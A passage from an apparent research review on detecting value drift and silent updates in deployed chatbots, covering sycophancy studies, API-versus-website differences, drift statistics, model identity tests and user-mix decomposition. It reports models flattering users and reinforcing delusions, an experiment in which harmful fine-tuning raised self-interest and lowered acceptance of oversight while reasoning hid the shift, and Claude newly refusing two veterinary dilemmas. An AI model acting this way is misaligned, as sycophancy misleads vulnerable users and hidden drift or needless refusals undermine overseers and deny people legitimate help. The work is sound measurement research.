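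The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither document measures sycophancy before and after the update, so we can judge the size of the change only from OpenAI's description and its decision to withdraw the update.

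This case looks more like value drift than the prime-number case does, because the model's behavior changed in a way that OpenAI did not want and that its published rules for its models discourage. But the change came from replacing one version with another. OpenAI describes each such update as new post-training, which starts from a pre-trained base model. If the April version was made this way, it was a separate branch from the base model, not a later stage of the version it replaced. By contrast, each saved copy that Bhatia and colleagues followed through training developed out of the one before. OpenAI ended the episode by restoring the old weights rather than correcting the new ones.

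OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Users could be expected to like a sycophantic model, so their approval was a poor check on one trained partly to win it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behavior problems block a launch.

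### One alias in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report a larger reversal in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how ChatGPT's models respond to people sliding into delusion. Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations across 14 scenarios. In one, the user has slept for two hours and believes that the elevators are obeying their thoughts. In another, the user suspects that redactions in vaccine contracts hide something.

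Graders checked every reply for four negative behaviors: sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions, and harmful advice. They also checked for four positive ones: pushing back, calming the user down, changing the subject to something safer, and recommending outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In early October 2025, the researchers sent these conversations to gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias OpenAI provided for developers. They compared the results with mid-August conversations that used the same alias and began with the same 14 prompts. Negative behaviors had been about ten times as common as positive ones in August, but by October positive behaviors were more common by a roughly similar factor.

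The August data came from SpiralBench, a separate project run by coauthor Sam Paech, so the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways. If a difference in method had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected chatgpt-4o-latest too, but that model's rates were roughly equal in both months. This is only a partial check, because GPT-4o showed so few positive behaviors that it had little room to get worse.

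The size of the reversal is also uncertain because it depends on GPT-5's grades. The human graders, who saw only the October conversations, gave average scores of 5.05 for positive behaviors and 1.95 for negative ones, a ratio of less than three to one.

Kirgis and colleagues write that the behavior changed "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same", but only the name is known to have stayed the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time, so new weights are the most likely explanation. They also argue that safety testing is practically worthless when the deployed system can change the next day. This is a fair complaint for people who use ChatGPT itself, because they cannot choose a snapshot. It goes too far for developers, who can request a dated snapshot, although the model behind a dated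 name could also change.

### The website and the developer interface

Two people can also use the same model name on the same day and get different conduct. Most researchers test a model through its API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, while most of the public uses a website or an app. Kirgis and colleagues tested both routes, and their human graders gave these average scores per turn:

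| Model and route | Negative behaviors | Positive behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

The API version of GPT-4o behaved much worse than the one in ChatGPT, which recommended outside help about 40 times as often. The differences for GPT-5 are small and could be chance, since there were only 14 conversations per row. The website may add a system prompt and filters, and OpenAI has said it may route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. Someone who tested GPT-4o through the API in spring and through ChatGPT in autumn could therefore report a large improvement even if nothing had changed.

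The gap between the two routes can also help locate a change. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement started from accepted ideas about kinship in evolution and moved to the unsupported conclusion that migration erodes an ethnic group's genetic interests. The table gives the average ratings from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

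| Dates | Model | Website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3, 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| November 8 to 11, 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| November 23 to 24, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| February 14 to 15, 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In the first period, the website's ratings ranged from 10 to 92. A week later they were all between 70 and 75, while the API's average was the same. On November 7, Musk had shared a post citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official record of a change. The steady API result suggests that the weights behind the Grok 4 identifier had not changed, and that xAI had changed something on the website.

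The website's ratings may have changed because of a new system prompt, or because the website had begun to send questions to a different model. When the researchers tested Grok 4 Fast through the API later that month, it gave a rating of exactly 70 every time, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave ratings between 70 and 75. A switch to one of the Fast models would explain the website's new ratings at least as well as a new system prompt would. If the website did switch, Grok 4 had not become more sympathetic to the claim, and people who thought they were asking Grok 4 were asking another model.

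The fall to 5.5 in February is harder to interpret as a change of view. Thirteen of the website's 15 answers were just a zero, and the other two were 40 and 42. In one run the model wrote 40 and then added a zero as a second answer. Scarso and colleagues interpret this as a malfunction. The slower Grok models on the same website, which explained their ratings, averaged 19.0 and 33.7.

Other models also differed between the two routes, in no consistent direction. GPT-4.1 gave 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 15.0 and 35.7. Scarso and colleagues conclude that a commercial model's stance on such claims depends on how the provider deploys it and is not a property of the model. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because deployment made little difference to some models' answers on this question. GPT-5.2 gave 20.0 and 20.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave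 15.0 and 17.0 in February.

They also describe how refusals disappeared in later versions. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times to rate the statement, on the grounds that a number would lend it credibility. Claude Opus 4.6 rated it 15 out of 100. The later model was more willing to answer but still rejected the claim, so the change was mainly in how it expressed disapproval.

### Thirty days of the same questions

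Comparing two or three dates can't show how often such changes happen. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to chatbots twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 invented reforms. He tested five combinations of model and settings from Anthropic, Google and Mistral through their ordinary websites, and found three changes that happened while the model's name stayed the same.

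The Mistral change lasted. On September 27 the company moved his account to a new version of its website, and the most visible difference was a renamed option. From that day, the chatbot's confidence in its scores of presidential actions fell from about 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the average size of those scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5. Its judgments also moved much closer to those of the other chatbots. Mistral's documentation had named the family of models behind the old option but does not identify the model behind the new one.

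On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 scored more actions as zero, meaning no material long-term effect. The share of zeros rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at one effort setting and from 2.5% to 14.3% at the other. The model changed back on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the shift.

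When asked when its training data ended, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration. Its scores for the presidents' actions hardly changed. A different model can therefore give much the same judgments. Opus 5's judgments, by contrast, changed while the length of its comments and its answers about its training data stayed the same.

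Apart from these episodes, the judgments changed very little. After 25 days, the scores from the Claude and Gemini chatbots differed from their earlier ones by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, including ordinary randomness. Chatbots from different companies differed by more than that on the same day. Much of the change appeared after one day, when the scores differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than they did between two runs on the same day. Vasilyev attributes this jump mostly to the order of the questions, which he shuffled every day. The next 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points.

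### Moral and political answers across releases

Evidence over longer periods comes mainly from comparing successive releases. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but shifted slightly to the right, and the shift often coincided with new releases. The answers also became more hedged over time.

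These two trends may be connected. Vasilyev notes that earlier studies typically found language models to be left of center. If such a model becomes more cautious, its answers will move towards the center and register as a shift to the right, even though the model has not become more conservative. A sudden change at a release also points to replacement, since new weights are the obvious explanation.

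Gradual change is harder to interpret. Vasilyev describes a study by Cen and colleagues (2025), who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found both sudden steps and slow drift. A slow trend need not mean that any model was slowly changing. If a provider moves a share p of its traffic from old weights to new ones, the average rate of some answer is

R = (1 − p) × R_old + p × R_new

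Suppose the old model supports a policy 40% of the time and the new one 60% of the time. If requests are gradually shifted from the old model to the new one over a month, an observer will see support climb smoothly from 40% to 60%, although each model's rate stays the same. Search results can also make a model's answers change over time, by adding each day's news to the context.

Even a clear difference between two releases is weak evidence of a trend. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models treat politically opposed versions of a request, in both tone and helpfulness. GPT-4o scored 40.4%, GPT-5 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. Depending on which two releases were compared, OpenAI's models would appear to have declined steeply (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) or improved steadily (GPT-4o to GPT-5.5). xAI's models rose from 50.5% for Grok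 4 to 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 48.4% for Grok 4.3.

A new release can also change which users get an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same political conversations, with users of different political identities, on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. The two releases differed in which users they answered and in the content of their answers. The data can't show why, and nobody can run a follow-up test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

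Models with public weights avoid that problem, since anyone who has saved the old version can test it again. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same trustworthiness tests on three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The average difference between neighboring generations was well above what they would expect if nothing had changed. Developers nevertheless often treat a score from one version as if it applied to the next.

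Zhang and colleagues make the broadest claim about the direction of change. They report that successive releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families expressed different values, with later ones clustering more tightly around a center. But in their own figures, the spread of a GPT model's answers grows from 0.099 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5, which doesn't fit that pattern. Their recommendation that anyone who reports a model's values should state the exact version is more modest and easier to accept.

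A real trend across releases would be more like a change in a company's policy than a change in someone's character. Developers choose the training data and rewards for each new model, and they can reverse the trend with the next one. On the service view, the trend would still matter.

### What providers disclose

Providers know which weights, prompts and filters they are using, so they could settle most of these questions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much providers tell the public. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behavior for users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. This includes changes to filters, system prompts and routing as well as to weights.

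A scorecard published in August 2026 rated nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover subjects such as version names, records of changes and the retirement of old models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
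|---|---|
| gives models dated or versioned identifiers | 9 |
| publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 |
| lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for a model called gpt-5-main. Developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the report whether that is the version it tested. Readers also can't tell from the report whether it applies to gpt-5-chat-latest in August 2025, in October or in neither month. Seven of the nine companies run a public chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot it is using.

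The scorecard measures how much companies disclose, not how often their models change. A company that never changed its models but published little about them would score badly. DeepSeek, by contrast, moved its alias deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months and listed them in its release notes. One person did the scoring, but the coauthor then checked the evidence behind each score.

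Outsiders who want to run their own checks also face contractual obstacles. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive uses in ways that might cover it. At least one company, Replicate, gives evaluators an alternative to taking a provider's word. It hosts other developers' models and labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the contents of the files. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the version on offer is identical to the one they tested.

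## How to tell a changed model from noise and serving faults

A matching hash shows that two sets of weights are identical, but identical weights can score differently on the same test from one day to the next. Some of the difference is noise, which would average out over enough repeats, and some may come from faults in the hardware or software running the model. Anyone who reports that a model's values have changed needs to know how large a difference noise and faults could produce by themselves.

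### Why an unchanged model varies

Most of the noise usually comes from sampling. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two small, older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, this ratio was 0.99 for both models, so almost every reply was different. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, it was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama, or about seven and three distinct replies in 30 runs. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so the figures don't show how often the models changed their advice.

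Even at temperature zero, replies can vary because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* confirms that APIs give varying results even at temperature zero, and explains that the batch size keeps changing with the load on the servers.

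These tiny differences in rounding can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the replies may then diverge. According to msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens. Batching can't explain all such variation, because Nicholson's Llama ran locally, with fixed seeds and one request at a time, and still gave more than one reply to some prompts.

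A language model that grades the replies adds its own errors. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had a judge model score the same 600 replies twice, and the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In his main comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the randomness of the tested models accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions therefore improved precision more than a better judge would have.

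If a judge is always too lenient, its leniency largely cancels out when it grades both versions of a model, but only if the judge stays the same. If a researcher calls the judge through an alias and the provider updates the model behind it, the tested model will seem to have drifted even if it hasn't changed.

### A calibrated test

Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, compares a drift test to a laboratory scale, which people should check against itself and against known weights before trusting it. He ran such checks on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. His main set of 30 questions, each worded in six ways, measured self-interest, meaning whether a model takes more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Other sets measured whether a model accepts being stopped or modified and whether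 it refuses harmful requests.

Both versions of a model answer the same questions, and the analysis compares them question by question. Because the questions are fixed, a change in what users ask can't affect the result. Drift is then

drift = aligned rate of the changed version − aligned rate of the reference version

where the aligned rate is the percentage of answers that the judge labels as aligned. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent pieces of evidence.

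The null test compares a version with itself. Kaplan had 40 versions answer the self-interest questions twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

To check that the test responds to real changes, Kaplan changed the models by known amounts. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions after replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He trained the reference version only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change a model. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on good medical advice.

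The smallest drift that such a test will probably detect is

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured drift. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drift of the minimum size. If the standard error is 1.1 points, the minimum detectable drift is about 3 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. On self-interest, the smallest drift Kaplan's test could detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama, whose answers varied more.

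When the test detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In one comparison this range was ±3 points. In others, such as Llama before and after training on correct advice, he couldn't rule out a drift of 5 points. "No change detected" is a much weaker result in those cases, and readers couldn't tell without the range.

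Kaplan found no such statement of precision in earlier work on named models, including the studies by Chen, Zaharia and Zou and by Kirgis and colleagues. Rare behavior is especially hard to track. A study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9%.

A null test also covers only the noise present during the test. Kaplan's scores for the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift he could detect. An outsider testing a provider's model can't choose the server, so they should spread the repeats over several days. Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates.

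### Why an overall score can miss a shift

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dispositions on Qwen with reasoning on. After training on harmful advice only, self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. The overall aligned rate fell by only 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so anyone looking at that rate alone would have seen no clear change.

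An overall score is a weighted average, so its change is

ΔS = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₇Δ₇

where each Δ is the change in one disposition and each w is its weight. If all seven count equally and only one falls, by 18 points, the overall score falls by 18/7, or about 2.6 points. Opposite changes can also cancel. With equal weights, the other five dispositions in Kaplan's run must have improved by about 3 points on average, which could easily be chance.

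Reporting seven separate scores creates a different risk, that one may look alarming by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two dispositions whose scores had moved and retested them. The new questions showed a smaller but still clear drift in self-interest, 12 points instead of 18, while the result for oversight was too weak to rely on.

### When reasoning hides a change

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until nearly all the advice in it was bad. Kaplan then ran the same questions on the same weights with reasoning off.

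| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

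At 75%, the model appeared unchanged in one setting but had drifted by 30 points in the other. Kaplan also measured its activations, which had moved 71% as far in the direction associated with power-seeking as those of the model trained only on harmful advice. Training had clearly changed a disposition, and reasoning kept that change out of the answers.

The model doesn't seem to have been hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers. At 75%, Kaplan found misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in only six of 349 cases. Just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5, even though the software usually interrupted the model before it had finished. Filling the same space with repeated dots or a stock sentence also seemed to help, but much less.

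Kaplan offers several explanations. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so training on them may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. With reasoning on, nearly all answers to these questions are aligned, which leaves less room for differences, though this can't account for a gap of 30 points. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

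The result also limits what we can conclude from another of Kaplan's experiments. He put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt of the unmodified Qwen, written as if the model had given the advice itself. The model's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score after correct exchanges, though it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions. He ran this experiment only with reasoning on, so reasoning may have hidden an effect of the examples.

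A provider can therefore change a model's behavior by changing how much it reasons, which changes s but leaves the weights w fixed. For the model trained on 75% harmful advice, switching reasoning off lowers the share of aligned answers on self-interest from about 95% to 57%. Even for the unmodified Qwen, the share falls from about 96% to 83%. Companies have a reason to cut reasoning, since it takes time and money. A safety test run with reasoning on is weak evidence of how the same model will behave after such a change.

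### A change behind a pinned name

A comparable change may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the summer of 2026. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) studied a weakness of yes-or-no questions. A model may answer no both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it, so its answers depend partly on the form of the question. Huang measured the influences on the answers separately by varying the verb and the order of the printed options across 20 moral dilemmas.

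A supplement compares Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August, under a model identifier whose weights Anthropic promises not to change. With reasoning off, the effect of printing order fell from 0.176 to 0.091 in seven weeks, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. A related measure, which compares answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions, was 0.273 both times, so a summary that tracked only this measure would have missed the change.

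To measure ordinary variation in answers, Huang repeated identical prompts on other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. The rate for GPT-5.6-Luna was only 85.6% after 3 to 14 days, so a level of disagreement that would be unusual for one model is normal for another. None of these repeats used Sonnet 4.6, and the rate at which single answers agree isn't directly comparable with the size of an order effect. Running Sonnet 4.6 twice in June would have been the best null test. The estimate of the fall uses only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found declines of 41% to 48%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

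Huang can't identify the cause. It may be in the software around the weights, but Huang found no notice of a change that would explain the result, and nobody outside the company can inspect that software.

A change in an order effect can be mistaken for a change in values. Suppose a moral survey always lists "yes" first. If a model's tendency to pick the first option weakens, it will answer "yes" less often and seem to have become stricter, even though its view of the dilemmas is the same.

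Two other changes over the same weeks matter more for conduct. Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas set in a veterinary practice. It also stopped reasoning when Huang requested a low level of reasoning, having done so in 59% of runs in June but in none in August. The requested setting was the same, so a user would have had no warning. Given Kaplan's result, there is good reason to repeat a model's safety tests when it stops reasoning, even if its weights haven't changed.

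### The Claude faults of 2025

A model's behavior can also change by accident while its name stays the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's replies had become worse. In a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic attributed the problem to "infrastructure bugs alone" and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

InfoQ (2025) summarizes three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Another corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and of Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third, a compiler error in the step that picks out the most likely tokens, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, also lists Opus 3 as affected. Because the symptoms differed between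 platforms, the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to see in an average. Suppose a bug lowered the share of careful answers by 30 points among the requests it affected. In an hour when it affected 16% of requests, the overall share would fall by 4.8 points, and in most hours it would fall by less. A test with 30 questions could easily miss the drop, while a user who hit the bug several times in a row might be sure that the model had changed.

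Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, so outsiders can investigate by sending the same questions at different hours and through different cloud services. New weights should eventually affect every route, whereas a faulty server affects only the requests that reach it. Questions that have nothing to do with values, such as spelling or arithmetic, also help, because corrupted output would probably damage those answers too. We know the causes in this case only from Anthropic's own account.

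### Testing whether an API serves the same model

Outsiders can also test for any change at all, without deciding in advance what kind to look for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies from an API and from a reference, which can be the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. They then ask whether both sets could have come from the same probabilities:

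M = K(ref, ref) + K(API, API) − 2 × K(ref, API)

K is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies also match at 12, and a reference reply and an API reply match at 9. Then M is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the API served the reference model, a reference reply and an API reply would match about as often as two replies from the same source, and M would be close to zero. To test whether 6 is more than chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates M each time.

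The test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%, using about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. The alterations included storing the weights less precisely to save money and adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from those weights than an entirely different model would be.

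Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a cheaper signal. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this many times, because the numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed. They average the log probability of each token over the repeats and compare two periods:

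S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

They monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1, meaning the tokens' probabilities had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They would therefore have missed many smaller changes, so the fact that they found none at OpenAI doesn't show that OpenAI changed nothing. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

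The method works only with APIs that return log probabilities, as 23% of those on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Chauvin and colleagues also can't use it to tell a new model from new hardware. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. *DiFR* (2025) makes the related point that Model Equality Testing and a similar method based on ranks check only whether the replies are statistically consistent with a reference model.

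None of these tests measures values. They may detect a change when a provider moves a model to different chips, even if the model's advice stays the same. Kaplan's readings of activations had the same weakness. Training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and harmful content then added a further shift only about half as large. The tests can also miss changes, because a model's first token after "x" can stay the same when a new filter blocks some of its replies or a new system prompt changes how it behaves on the website that most people use.

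An identity test that takes little compute is still useful for deciding when to look more closely. A hospital that relies on a chatbot could run one every hour. It could also keep a fixed set of medical and ethical questions, along with last month's answers and the results of a null test. If the identity test flagged a change, the hospital could ask those questions again, with reasoning on and off, and check whether the advice had changed more than it does on an ordinary day.

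## How a change in users can look like a change in values

The hospital's fixed questions could reveal a change in the chatbot's advice, but not a change in what patients asked about. When real conversations are monitored instead, a model's overall record can get better or worse because people ask for different things, even if the model stays the same, as with the trolley dashboard.

Suppose a provider checks its chatbot's conversations for uncharacteristic replies, such as flattery of someone who is plainly wrong. In January, 90% of requests concern coding and 10% concern emotional matters. The chatbot gives an uncharacteristic reply to 0.5% of the coding requests and 6% of the emotional ones. Its overall rate is

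0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.05%

By June, emotional requests make up 40% of the total. The model and both of its rates are the same as before, but the overall rate is now

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 6% = 2.7%

In July, the provider releases an update that halves the rate for emotional requests to 3%, which brings the overall rate down to 1.5%. Someone who compared January with July would see a rise of 0.45 percentage points and might well blame the update, even though it lowered the rate.

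### Separating the mix from the model

Demographers also face this problem. In the Netherlands, annual deaths per 1,000 people rose from 8.63 to 8.70 between 1991 and 1997 because the population aged, even though the risk of dying at a given age fell on average. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) calculates that the falling risks lowered the death rate by 0.075 a year, while the changing age structure raised it by 0.087.

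The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a simple way to make such a split in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which for a chatbot becomes

C′ − C = Σ (d′ₖ − dₖ) × (rₖ + r′ₖ)/2 + Σ (r′ₖ − rₖ) × (dₖ + d′ₖ)/2

Here C is the overall rate, dₖ is the share of requests in group k, rₖ is the rate of uncharacteristic replies in that group, and a prime marks the later date. The first sum multiplies each change in share by the average rate, which gives the part due to the mix of requests. The second multiplies each change in rate by the average share, which gives the part due to the model. For January and July, in percentage points:

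| Requests | Due to the mix | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.30 × 0.5 = −0.15 | 0 × 0.75 = 0 |
| Emotional | +0.30 × 4.5 = +1.35 | −3 × 0.25 = −0.75 |
| Total | +1.20 | −0.75 |

The two totals add up to the net rise of 0.45 points.

The formula uses averages because the order of the changes affects their size. In the example, the mix changed first and added 1.65 points, and the update then removed 1.20. If the update had come first, it would have removed only 0.30 points, because few people were making emotional requests, and the new mix would then have added 0.75. Kitagawa's figures lie halfway between these two accounts. They divide the change fairly, but −0.75 understates the update's effect on the people using the chatbot in July. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports the interaction between the two changes separately. In that version, the mix adds 1.65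 points, the update removes 0.30 and the interaction removes 0.90.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the shares and rates, not individual records. A provider could therefore publish these figures in a short table each month and let outsiders do the calculation, without revealing anyone's conversations.

### When the groups are too coarse

The formula counts any change inside a group as a change in the model, even if it came from the users. Suppose the emotional requests include everyday worries, with a rate of 2%, and crises, with a rate of 22%. In January, a fifth of them are crises, which gives the average of 6%. If only a twentieth are crises in July, the average falls to 3% without any update to the model. The formula would still attribute −0.75 points to the model.

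Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each. A group with 1,000 conversations a month and a 0.5% rate of uncharacteristic replies would have about five such replies a month, so three in one month and eight in the next could easily be chance. Sorting can also go wrong if the classifier reads whole conversations. A chatbot that starts asking programmers about their stress could turn coding conversations into emotional ones, and the formula would count this change in the chatbot's behavior as a change in the mix of conversations.

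Even with perfect groups, the method can't show what causes a difference. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which uses it to compare women and men, describes the split as arithmetic that does not identify a mechanism. Similarly, a lower rate for emotional requests could come from new weights, a new filter or users phrasing their requests differently.

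If the provider has kept the old snapshot and a sample of old requests, it can avoid groups altogether by sending each set of requests to each version:

| | January's model | July's model |
|---|---|---|
| January's requests | 1.05% | 0.75% |
| July's requests | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Reading across a row shows the effect of the update, and reading down a column shows the effect of the change in users. This comparison works best for single messages, because a user's later messages in a long conversation respond to what the original model wrote and may not make sense as replies to another model.

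### How use has shifted

There is good evidence that the mix of requests changes quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gap between men and women narrowed greatly, and use grew faster in lower-income countries.

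Claude's users have changed too. *Learning curves* (2026), part of Anthropic's Economic Index series on how people use Claude, compared February 2026 with November 2025. The Decoder reports that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while work hardly changed. Anthropic attributes these shifts to student breaks and its Super Bowl advertising, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points elsewhere. The advertising brought in new users who were more likely to have personal questions.

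Some changes in how people use a model recur every week. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. A researcher who compared a Wednesday in spring with a Saturday in autumn could mistake this weekly difference for a change in the model.

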